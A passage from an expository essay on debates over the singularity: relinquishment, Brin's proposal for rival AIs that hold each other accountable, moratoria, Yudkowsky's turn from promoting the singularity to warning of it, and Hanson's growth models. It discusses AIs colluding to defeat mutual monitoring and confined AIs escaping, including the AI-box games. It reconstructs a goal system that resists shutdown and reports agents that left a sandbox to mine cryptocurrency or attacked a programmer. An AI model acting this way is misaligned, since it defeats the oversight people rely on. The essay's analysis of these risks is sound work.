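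More argued that a ban only some people obeyed would be worse than no ban, because it would disarm responsible developers and leave the most powerful tools to "those full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". Kurzweil's essay *Promise and Peril* (2000) also predicted that broad bans would push the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation. This objection is serious wherever a small hidden laboratory can match a large open one. If the work needs thousands of specialists and as much electricity as a town, going underground slows it considerably, and slowing rivals may be the purpose of the ban.

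Kurzweil accepted some relinquishment but asked at what level people should practise it. Kaczynski wanted to give up all modern technology and Joy wanted to give up certain fields. Kurzweil thought even giving up a field was impossible, because nanotechnology will be the end result of thousands of separate projects to make things smaller. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular designs, such as machines able to replicate in the natural environment. Max More accepted this as a partial safeguard and gave two examples. One was Drexler's recommendation to build nanomachines that quickly stop working without some ingredient that is rare in nature. The other was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which the machines have to receive some of their instructions from outside, so an operator can stop them by ending the broadcast.

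These designs would make accidents less likely, but nobody can force a terrorist to use them. More admitted this and concluded that open societies had to develop the technologies faster to defend themselves. Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but antivirus software and repairs had held the damage to a small fraction of the networks' benefits. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, and answered that this makes more people willing to release them and makes society try less hard to stop them.

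Kurzweil is probably right about motives, but his comparison with computer viruses leaves out the harm done while defenders are learning. Engineers improved antivirus software by studying the damage from viruses that got through. They could restore the infected machines from backups, but nobody can bring back people who die in an epidemic.

More also described what people would lose by relinquishing these technologies. Implants were already restoring hearing and sight, and he expected the same fields to cure diseases and eventually ageing, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". In his view, delay would make people complicit in deaths that research could prevent. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which one outcome is so bad that avoiding it seems worth any small sacrifice. More objected that relinquishment would require a large sacrifice and had practically no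 chance of working.

More also wrote that relinquishment would not necessarily be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". He valued the search for knowledge and the drive to exceed human limits, so better evidence about consequences and their likelihood might not settle the dispute. Someone may accept a lower chance of survival for themselves in pursuit of these goals, but it is harder to justify imposing that risk on billions of people who do not share this ambition, and More did not say why they should bear it.

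### Brin's third position

Brin had described the same danger before Joy's essay appeared, writing in his comment for Hanson's debate that the means of mass destruction were spreading to nations, groups and individuals. He also placed the singularity in a long tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of being through knowledge and skill. Marxists and Freudians believed the right theory would make people happier. Others put their faith in eugenics, in nuclear power too cheap to meter, in space colonies, and most recently in encrypting every message on the internet. Brin noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society.

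He nevertheless considered a singularity very likely, and saw three possible outcomes:

- a singularity, or at least a shift to a wiser and more knowledgeable society
- self-destruction
- a retreat into a more traditional society that discourages dangerous exploration

One of Brin's reasons was that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". That is a good reason to work for the first outcome, but it does not make that outcome more likely. In a later essay, *Singularities and Nightmares*, Brin corrected another weakness by dividing the first outcome in two. In a positive singularity, ordinary people can take part in the advances if they want to, while in a negative one, technology advances rapidly but the new minds abuse people or leave them behind. He associated Joy with retreat, and warned that a society able to suppress whole branches of knowledge would probably resemble the rigid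 hierarchies that ruled most people for thousands of years.

Brin's own remedy was what he called reciprocal accountability. In *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, an essay that IEET published around 2009, he argued that everyone is deluded in some way and that no method allows a mind to find all its own mistakes. Other people can often find them, and he argued that markets, democracy, science and courts work because rivals have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. He expected artificial minds to be deluded too, and wanted a wide variety of them to argue "politely, and under civil rules" while ordinary people watched, much as most citizens now watch experts disagree.

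Brin gave his fullest statement some years later in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, where he rejected three common proposals. He thought that people would accept neither renunciation nor tight regulation unless some disaster frightened them into it. He also doubted that companies and nations would make the effort to build in rules like Asimov's laws of robotics, and expected clever machines to interpret any such rules like lawyers. He argued that thousands of years of preaching had done little to improve the worst people, and that kings and monopolists had been limited by rivals with the power to resist. So he wanted more AIs, as long as they were independent, "relatively equal" and had reasons to hold one another accountable.

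In Brin's *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he set out what this would require:

1. The most powerful AIs must be separate individuals, since a single system or one company's obedient servants cannot be rivals.
2. An AI that exposes another's faults must gain something from it, such as memory, processing power or access to resources in the real world.
3. AIs that grow and behave well may reproduce by dividing into smaller ones, so that none becomes too large to compete fairly.

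The first condition requires a way to tell one AI from another. A program can run in many places at once, and its operators can delete and restart it, so it is unclear whom to punish or reward. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, his 2023 essay for *Wired*, Brin proposed giving each AI a registered name and a physical home for the core of its program. By 2026 he wanted a compulsory digital licence for every AI agent, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026).

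Brin's proposal is less of an alternative to government control than he makes it sound. A compulsory licence for every agent is tight regulation, which he had said nobody would adopt without a disaster. Someone has to issue the licences, catch unlicensed agents and pay the informers, and has to be stronger than the AIs, at least at the beginning. In 2023 Brin had agreed with a reader who pointed out that competitive games need rules and referees.

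### Would the machines play by the rules?

Critics objected in 2009 that Brin assumed what he needed to prove. In a reply quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, Michael Anissimov argued that humans want to belong to a society because they evolved in groups for millions of years, and that most possible minds would not care about an invitation to join one. In *Friendlier AI through politics*, a discussion on LessWrong, a participant added that AIs which compete without using force on one another already have a very important value built in. Anyone who can build that in has solved a good part of the problem Brin hoped to avoid.

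The Foresight Institute answered that Brin did not rely on gratitude, and that the advantages of belonging to a civilisation are so great that a rational AI will have no choice but to join one. Brin argued similarly that rival AIs might want human allies, whose resources could tip the balance between them, and that intelligent machines would notice that the only society ever to create them was a fairly open and competitive one. These incentives are real, but they depend on the balance of power. An AI that could take what it wanted would gain much less from trade and law than a small country, which gains a great deal because it cannot.

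Brin also hoped that AIs might choose to slow down. In his novel *Existence*, a machine shows that it is truly intelligent by refusing to design the successor that would make it obsolete. But Good had pointed out in 1962 that such a machine could improve itself instead.

Three cases test the plan more severely.

**Attack may be easier than defence.** Competition corrects errors after someone notices them. This is tolerable for fraud or a bad scientific theory, but it is too late for a weapon that kills most of its victims before anyone can respond. In a May 2026 update to *AIlien Minds*, Brin (2026) quoted an argument that only AI of equal strength can defend against an attack by AI. He also mentioned Anthropic's model Mythos, which finds software security flaws very quickly, so that people can repair or exploit them. Repair takes longer, because an attacker needs one flaw on one machine,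 while defenders have to write a repair, test it and install it everywhere.

Brin appeals to nature, where ecosystems have recovered from species that multiplied out of control. But many species in those ecosystems died out, and humanity is comparable to one of the species rather than to the whole ecosystem.

**AIs may collude.** Brin's second condition is that AIs be rewarded for informing on one another, but an AI that informs loses whatever it was gaining by staying silent. Suppose two AIs each gain one unit a month from a secret arrangement and expect it to last 20 months. Neither would inform for a reward of less than 20 units. Governments break up some price-fixing cartels with a similar method, by letting the first company to confess go unpunished. This works partly because companies can expect the courts to uphold the promise of leniency.

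Adding more watchers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five AIs watch a sixth, and each misses a plot one time in five, all five will miss it about three times in ten thousand, provided their errors are independent. If they are near copies with the same blind spot, they will all miss it one time in five, which is no better than a single watcher. Brin's own evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. He reports that language models have passed traits to newer models through hidden signals in training data. On his publicity page for the book *AiLIEN MINDS*, he also warns that AIs given agency "collude and manipulate for advantage". He uses this against people who want to teach machines ethics, but it counts at least as much against a plan in which machines police one another.

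**One system may get far ahead.** Suppose eleven AIs start out equal. Ten of them double their abilities every year, and the eleventh doubles its abilities every six months. If abilities add up, the eleventh will be stronger than all the others combined in a little over three years. Until then, the others could still act together against it if they noticed in time. Afterwards, nobody could make it divide into smaller parts, as Brin's third condition requires. The historian Michael Bess, in *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), first asks whether the takeoff will be hard or soft, and only in the soft case asks whether one machine will become a "global hegemon". Brin's plan suits a soft takeoff without a hegemon.

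Brin does not claim that the plan is safe. He wrote in 2023 that some AI would of course try to cheat and take over, and that "there comes a point when you must trust your children". He finds most comfort in a route to AI that researchers seldom discuss, in which families raise robots in childlike bodies and teach them to think of themselves as human. People have done this with billions of human children, but children are born with much of what they need to feel affection and shame, and robots would not be.

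Brin is more persuasive when he criticises the alternative of keeping AIs locked up. He argues that strict confinement favours whichever AIs escape, and that these will be the ancestors of all later AIs. This holds if AIs vary, copy themselves and pass on their habits. If developers keep the number of systems small and do not build new ones from any that escaped, selection will be much weaker. Vinge's example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its guards is a better argument against confinement, because the prisoner needs to escape only once.

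### Which of Joy's fears have not come about

Joy thought the breakthrough leading to nanotechnological assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and that circuits made from single molecules would be enormously profitable by 2010. Neither happened. There has been no gray goo, and no lone biologist has released a White Plague. The origin of the Covid-19 pandemic remains in dispute, but even if it began with a laboratory accident, as some people believe, nobody meant it as a weapon. No robot species builds its own descendants, and robots have not priced people out of food and land.

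This record is weaker evidence about the total risk than it may seem. If Leslie's 30 per cent were spread evenly over five centuries, the risk would be about 0.07 per cent a year, and humanity would have had about a 98 per cent chance of surviving the 26 years since Joy's essay. Both Leslie and an optimist would therefore have predicted survival so far. The record is evidence against Joy's timetable for nanotechnology, and against his belief that knowledge alone would soon be enough to build a weapon, since turning a published design into a working one has remained difficult.

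Joy's forecast of intelligent machines by 2030 could still come true, but he expected them to arrive by a different route. He was counting on molecular electronics to sustain Moore's Law for another 30 years, with computing power doubling about every 18 months until computers were a million times as powerful. By about 2017 Brin thought that pace had ended and that progress in software was taking over. Joy also thought that replication inside a computer network was a nuisance that could at worst bring down the network, but today the troubling incidents involve software, not robots. Brin describes an AI agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba that left its test environment and began mining cryptocurrency without instructions. He says another agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, though he allows that a faulty prompt may explain this.

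Joy expected that dangerous technologies would not need large facilities, but the most capable AI models come from a handful of companies with vast data centres. His mistake helps his case for giving up such technologies, because inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a basement laboratory. This advantage may not last, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to match an older model, and anyone can copy a finished model once its developer has published it.

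### From relinquishment to prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but developers did not stop. In October 2025 the institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

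The 2025 statement asks for much less than Joy did. It concerns one technology instead of three, leaves most AI research alone and says when the ban should end. More's complaint about forgone cures applies less to it, because people could still develop narrower systems for medicine. The statement also puts the burden of proof on developers, whereas Joy had to persuade people that disaster was likely. But Joy's rule about verification still applies. Researchers use the same chips and many of the same methods for permitted and forbidden models, and nobody can say in advance exactly where superintelligence begins. A workable ban would have to cover something that inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used in a training run, so it would catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones.

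Brin opposes an AI moratorium in *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, which Metro Silicon Valley extracted from his 2026 book. (He dates the petition that Musk and Wozniak supported to early 2025, two years too late.) He accepts that one scientific moratorium worked in the 1970s, when biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments and met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, which laboratories then followed for decades. He thinks it succeeded because the important laboratories were few, well known and mature, and because their governments agreed. He sees none of these conditions in AI, where some developers expect trillions in profit and others work in secret. He adds that a forced pause might drive talented people to the secret laboratories. He cites the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom anti-communists drove out of the United States in the 1950s and who then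 helped to build China's missile programme.

Brin overstates the difference from 1975. The developers at the frontier are still few and well known, and in September 2026 the heads of several of them publicly agreed that progress should slow. A slowdown still lacks the agreement of governments and a way to check that everyone complies. The rewards for cheating are also far larger than they were for biologists in the 1970s.

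A cautious developer could also finish a powerful model and not release it, without waiting for any agreement. This falls short of relinquishment, because the company still has the model and can use it to build the next one. Withholding the model also removes the protection Brin relies on. Outsiders cannot find faults in a system they are not allowed to see, and a company that withholds its best model may get far ahead of its rivals before they find out.

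## Why did Eliezer Yudkowsky turn from promoting the singularity to warning of it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky was more committed to bringing about the singularity than any of the other twelve people who commented on Vinge's idea for Hanson's 1998 debate. He turned 19 that September. He warned readers in his comment that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superintelligent machines would improve human beings or take them apart for spare atoms. He would weigh the interests of both humans and machines while he could, but "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning against building superintelligent machines.

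### Why he sided with the machines

Yudkowsky's reasons in 1998 were moral ones. His comment relied on three premises:

1. Moral questions have true answers, just as factual questions do.
2. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding those answers.
3. Once it found them, it would act on them.

Yudkowsky concluded that creating a superintelligence was right, even if nobody could say what it would do. He wrote that if it exterminated people, its reasons would be so good that its victims would agree with them if they were as intelligent.

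Many philosophers accept the first premise, and the second is plausible if the first is true. The third is much weaker, because even human beings often know what they ought to do and do something else. Yudkowsky saw part of the difficulty. He admitted that if morality were arbitrary and came from evolution, he "could be suicidally wrong". He went ahead because he ranked any goal that reason might support above the goals people merely happen to have.

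*My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces the third premise to Yudkowsky's upbringing. His parents told him that experience mattered more than intelligence, and he concluded that people who said such things did not understand intelligence. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought of his own ethics, which he had worked out by reasoning, and of how hopeless it would be to explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. He decided that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". But the chimpanzee example shows only that some moral understanding requires intelligence, not that intelligence is enough.

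He also had a more formal argument, dating from 1997, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Let p be the probability that life has a meaning that a superintelligence could discover, and let G be the gain from acting on it. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, no outcome is better than any other, so building the machine cannot make things worse. The expected value of building it is therefore:

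p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = p × G

This is positive however small p is. The same reasoning may explain a remark in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message he sent to the Extropians list that September. He wrote that his dedication hardly changed as the probability of life having meaning, or of people surviving, varied between 0 and 90 per cent.

### From speed to "Friendly AI"

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his first web page about the singularity in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians (Yudkowsky, 1996). The page offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He had come across the idea in a book by Vinge and knew at once how he would spend his life. At first he assumed that ethical superintelligences would let him live and raise him to their level.

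By September 1998 he had dropped this assumption. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he was still sure the machines would be ethical, but he thought they might need people's atoms for efficiency. He was prepared to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and everyone else, and he asked whether it was so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". So he had known for years before he began to warn of it that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he had believed that it would have a good reason.

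He took the same view of humanity's purpose in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), where he wrote that our role is "to become or create our successors". He feared that humanity would die without creating any. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and proposed to build an AI before anyone could use nanotechnology in a war. He set a deadline of 2010 but preferred 2005.

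Yudkowsky planned for volunteers to write a free, open-source AI that would first help programmers find bugs. Companies would want it for that purpose, and an industry would develop around it and improve it. Eventually the developers would build a "seed AI", less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself repeatedly. If governments regulated AI research, he was ready to evade the rules or move the project to Australia or even China. He defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, though he thought billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure".

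In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian Atkins, who funded it, and Sabine Atkins. Accounts of its original aim differ. MIRI states that the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms from 2000 onwards listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". MIRI's account is probably right, because charities complete these forms after the year has ended and Yudkowsky's ideas were changing quickly at the time.

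Yudkowsky's change of view began with a question he considered minor. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled thinking in 2000 that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning, which would give them a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the work and would presumably rather live.

This preference puts a loss where the 1997 calculation had a zero. If L is what people would lose when a superintelligence destroys them for nothing, the expected value becomes:

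p × G − (1 − p) × L

If p is 10 per cent and G and L are equal, the result is a loss of 0.8 G, so the decision now depends on the possibility Yudkowsky had dismissed. But in 2000 he still thought it unlikely, and he looked for a fallback morality to give the machine in case it could not discover one for itself.

Yudkowsky developed the fallback into a book-length design, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which asked what kind of goal system would make an AI benevolent. He expected programmers to make mistakes when they described the AI's goals, so he proposed that it treat their descriptions as evidence of what they meant and accept corrections. The Alignment Forum entry *Creating Friendly AI* describes one safeguard as a "controlled ascent", in which the AI delays a hard takeoff at the programmers' request while they catch up. Like Good's proviso about a docile machine, this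 safeguard works only if the AI is already willing to cooperate.

The institute was still in a hurry. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave the institute's long-term purpose as bringing about the singularity directly, and Yudkowsky planned to start programming as soon as he had the money.

In 2002 he also tested Vinge's claim that people could not safely lock up a superintelligence. Yudkowsky played the imprisoned AI and tried, by text alone, to persuade a volunteer playing the guard to let him out. Timelines records that he succeeded twice that year and once more in 2005. He later said that he lost two further games. The games are evidence that a person playing the AI can persuade some guards to let it out, but he has kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check how he did it.

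### The break of 2002

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he credited a science-fiction story he was writing with finally changing his mind. In the story, a physical effect forced a particular outcome without any thought. If the outcome was certain, so were the earlier events that led to it. Yudkowsky had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the imaginary effect gave him a third case. He called all three optimisation processes, meaning that they limit the future to a narrow range of possibilities.

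If intelligence, like natural selection, is a process that steers events towards some outcome, nothing about the steering guarantees that the outcome is good. Natural selection has produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, and few people expect it to reflect on a silly goal and give it up. Comparing intelligence to natural selection removed the temptation to expect this of a very intelligent being, which people tend to picture as someone wise.

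Yudkowsky then saw what his 1997 design would have done. He described only the result, but his 1998 comment makes it possible to reconstruct the steps:

1. Nobody knows the ultimate good, so the makers give the AI an interim goal, which is to become intelligent enough to discover it.
2. More intelligence requires more computers and energy, and the AI sets out to get them.
3. The AI is extremely good at this. It foresees that people might switch it off or use the same materials for something else, and it prevents them.
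4. It never finds a goal that logic alone compels every mind to adopt, because no such goal exists. The interim goal therefore stays in force.
5. The AI turns everything within its reach into computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

Nobody in this example is malicious, and the AI makes no mistakes in pursuing its goal. In 1998 Yudkowsky had offered a safety argument for the design. He thought that if an AI held its goals only because it could justify them, faulty reasoning would make the goals collapse and leave the machine inert. In this example the AI reasons correctly, so its goals don't collapse and nothing stops it.

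*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) places this realisation in late 2002, though Yudkowsky was not certain of his dates and one reader remembered the change as about a year earlier. His writings from the time support a gradual change, at least until 2001. But he concluded all at once that he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build such a machine safely. He had been comparing his project with its rivals, but being better than them would not help if his project was still not good enough.

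Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a researcher who solved friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. Another reader answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is a good reason for any one project to stop, but Legg's objection also has force, because a careful researcher who stops is no safer if someone else carries on.

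### Can a brilliant machine have a foolish goal?

By then Yudkowsky no longer believed that sufficient intelligence brings good goals. The two can vary separately, as in a program that lists its possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and chooses the one whose outcome scores highest. Greater intelligence improves the list and the predictions, but the scoring rule is separate, and a programmer could reverse it without making the predictions less accurate.

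In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky credited this insight to the philosopher David Hume. He compared a galaxy-spanning civilisation of strange, mostly happy minds with a universe in which most matter has become paperclips. Any mind that prefers the civilisation must compute that preference somewhere, and one can imagine another mind that computes the opposite. Bostrom had made a similar point in 1998, using park benches as his example, and later named the idea the orthogonality thesis.

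The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable, so a superintelligence should certainly be able to. Dung replies in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that the orthogonality thesis does not deny this. A superintelligence might know which goals are moral and be able to adopt them, but in most situations it would have no reason to. For example, if it wants paperclips, it can predict that it would make fewer of them after adopting moral goals.

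This reply is convincing for a machine with one clear and settled goal. It is less convincing for a mind with vague or conflicting goals, such as a human mind, because it has to resolve them somehow, and reflection may change what it wants. When a reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* objected that not every mind maximises a fixed measure of value, Yudkowsky agreed that people do not. Orthogonality therefore shows that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

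### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky took up that further question in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He argued that people misjudge AI because every intelligent mind they have met was human. He called one resulting error the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", which is to conclude that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them. The conclusion does not follow, because the superintelligence would also need a motive to build them.

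Some people thought friendly AI was impossible because a machine that can rewrite its own program can remove any goal its makers give it. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would first have to want to remove the goal. As an analogy, he said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. By the same reasoning, a machine would keep a bad goal as firmly as a good one.

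Yudkowsky distinguished two ways well-meaning makers of AI could fail. In a philosophical failure, they give the AI the goal they intended, but the goal is wrong. In a technical failure, the AI does not do what they thought they had designed it to do. He illustrated the second with a story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well in their tests, but they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

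The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making happiness their goal. Yudkowsky feared that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) includes Hibbard's reply that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

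Hibbard was right that the machine would know the difference between happiness and smiles. But it would receive its goal early, when it might still confuse the two. Once it became cleverer, it would understand that its makers had meant something else, but it might keep pursuing the goal it had. Today's language models strengthen Hibbard's argument. They can already explain why a picture of a smile is not happiness, so developers no longer have to define happiness from scratch, though they still have to make the system pursue what it understands.

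In 2008 Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to correct it. He therefore wanted researchers to solve the problem beforehand, though he did not propose a ban. If they succeeded, the AI could help with other global risks.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

By 2025 Yudkowsky had lost hope that researchers would solve the alignment problem (how to give AI the goals its makers intend) in time. MIRI now states that its own efforts failed and that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until researchers solve it.

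The book by Yudkowsky and Soares argues that developers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, without knowing what most of the numbers do, rather than by designing it piece by piece. This selects for good behaviour during training, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception and enjoy sweeteners without calories. The book argues that a superintelligence trained in a similar way would probably also end up with goals that nobody chose. It would not need to hate people to kill them, because it could use their atoms and the planet's energy for something else. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the book argues that people would not survive their first failure with a machine more powerful than all of humanity.

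The argument, like the title, is conditional and concerns superintelligence built with anything like present methods. In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated the subject online with Max More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he called language models black boxes and now regards Friendly AI as a failed project.

That report, written by a transhumanist who supports AI, answers that people are black boxes to one another too. Vita-More pointed out that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, but added, "We're not aligned." This is true, but people can live with such differences because nobody is strong enough to overpower everyone else. A superintelligence might be, and then its differences from us would matter far more.

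Others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, so that one layer would catch what another missed. This works well against accidents. But a machine that understands the safeguards could look for a way through all of them, so the layers offer the most protection while AI is too weak to do that. Whether they are enough depends partly on what developers can learn in that time about making stronger systems safe.

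Yudkowsky's near-certainty is harder to defend than his concern. If the argument has four steps and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only about 66 per cent likely. That would still be an appalling risk, but it would leave a substantial chance that people survive. Yudkowsky would put the burden of proof on those who expect success, because he thinks that safe designs are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. When researchers said he could not know that they would fail, he compared them in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* to people who ask how anyone can be sure they won't win the lottery. But developers test their systems and change the ones that behave badly, so their results are not random like a lottery's. The dispute is largely about how much this testing improves the odds when a system may behave well for the wrong reasons.

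*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) objects that Yudkowsky has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, such as his 2010 deadline for beating nanotechnology. The author later wrote that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. His record is a good reason not to accept his probabilities on trust, but it counts for much less against his arguments, which readers can assess for themselves.

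The case for Yudkowsky's proposal depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. Mindplex reports that he wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. Accepting such a war is reasonable if superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone. If the risk were a few per cent, the danger of the war becoming nuclear would be a much stronger objection to the treaty.

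### The hopes he kept

Yudkowsky remained a transhumanist. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, written after his change of mind, he called death and old age the worst of the misfortunes people are dealt. He also thought people should become more intelligent over time, not less. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun, and he later replaced the page with a series of essays. In 2015, he described for Edge a good future belonging to many kinds of strange minds, which did not have to be human.

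He also continued to take human enhancement seriously. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would like research organisations to work on raising human intelligence, and offered them all his ideas if someone would provide at least $100 million a year. In the 2026 debate he was sceptical of suggestions that people could make themselves safe by merging with AI or using it to enhance their minds.

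Yudkowsky's call to stop AI therefore differs from the relinquishment Joy proposed, which was partly meant to keep people human. Yudkowsky does not object to a posthuman future, and the halt MIRI wants would end once researchers knew how to align a superintelligence.

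## How fast could machine intelligence grow? Hanson against Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky was alarmed partly because he feared that an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, leaving no time to correct mistakes. Robin Hanson, who became an economist at George Mason University, has disputed forecasts of this kind since 1998. Hanson also thinks very fast growth is possible, but he expects the whole economy to speed up together, whereas Yudkowsky expects one machine to leave everyone else behind.

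### The easy improvements come first

In his comment on Vinge's essay, Hanson described how many people imagine an intelligence explosion. A machine works to make itself 1 per cent smarter. When it succeeds, it thinks 1 per cent faster, so the next improvement takes slightly less time. If the first improvement takes a month, the times in months form the series 1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² and so on, which sums to 101. The machine would therefore make infinitely many improvements in under eight and a half years.

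The calculation assumes that each improvement is as hard as the one before. Hanson replied that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and later years add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but the gains shrink. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, because chips had also become harder to design.

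Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher rate of growth. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and a new tool makes everyone 20 per cent more productive, output jumps by about six years' worth of ordinary growth, then goes on growing by 3 per cent a year. The tool raises the growth rate only if it also makes later improvements come sooner.

Without their computers, the chip engineers in his example might not have kept up with Moore's Law. If so, the extra intelligence did speed up progress, but the growing difficulty of the work cancelled out the gain. The example therefore shows that the two effects can balance, but not that they always will.

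### A simple model

A single equation can represent the dispute. Let I be the intelligence of a machine that works on improving itself, starting at 1, and let

dI/dt = I^p

The exponent p depends on how much a smarter machine speeds up the research and how much harder the research becomes. If every 1 per cent improvement is equally hard, a machine twice as intelligent makes it in half the time, and p is 2. If the difficulty grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence, each improvement takes the same time, and p is 1. If the difficulty grows faster than that, p is below 1.

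| p | Solution | I at t = 0.5 | I at t = 0.9 | I at t = 0.99 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2.00 | 10 | 100 | Infinite at t = 1 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | About 22,000 at t = 10 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 36 at t = 10 |

Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if p is above 1, and that time is 1/(p − 1). It takes ten times as long with p at 1.1 as with p at 2. A real machine would run out of energy or materials before becoming infinite, but the exponent still determines whether the growth rate rises, stays the same or falls.

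The three curves also look alike at the beginning. At t = 0.5 the machine has grown by 56 to 100 per cent, depending on the curve, so someone would need very precise early measurements to tell an explosion from ordinary growth.

### What fast growth requires of an economy

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked the same question about the whole economy. He used "capital" for anything that helps make products, including a musician's skills. Part of this capital makes more capital, and economic growth depends on how large that part is and how much it returns.

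His model has three steps. Investors prefer to consume now, so they demand a return equal to their impatience, about 3 per cent a year, plus the growth rate of consumption per head. They receive only part of what their projects produce, because other people copy the results. Total growth equals the share of capital invested multiplied by the full return on it. If s is the share invested, i the part of the return that investors keep, d their impatience and n population growth, the worst project that anyone undertakes must have a full return of

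(d − n)/(i − s)

For 1995 Hanson put n at 1.4 per cent, i at 50 per cent and s at 34 per cent, which gives a required return of 10 per cent and economic growth of 3.4 per cent. If s rose to 49 per cent, the economy would grow by 78 per cent a year, but even the worst project would need a return of 160 per cent.

Even an impressive invention is unlikely to achieve that on its own, because most production needs many things at once and is held back by whichever improves most slowly. Hanson's example was electricity. If generating it cost nothing, bills would fall only modestly, since consumers mostly paid for its transport. Similarly, cheap computers help a company less if it cannot find people who understand both computers and its business.

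Hanson thought all new technologies together might still produce very fast growth in roughly a century and a half. He reached this estimate by extending a savings trend inferred from rough data and assuming that investors' preferences stay the same. His point about bottlenecks does not depend on the trend or the assumption. Anyone who predicts explosive growth from AI has to explain why AI would improve nearly every kind of production, or why it would not need the kinds it doesn't improve.

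### Growth modes

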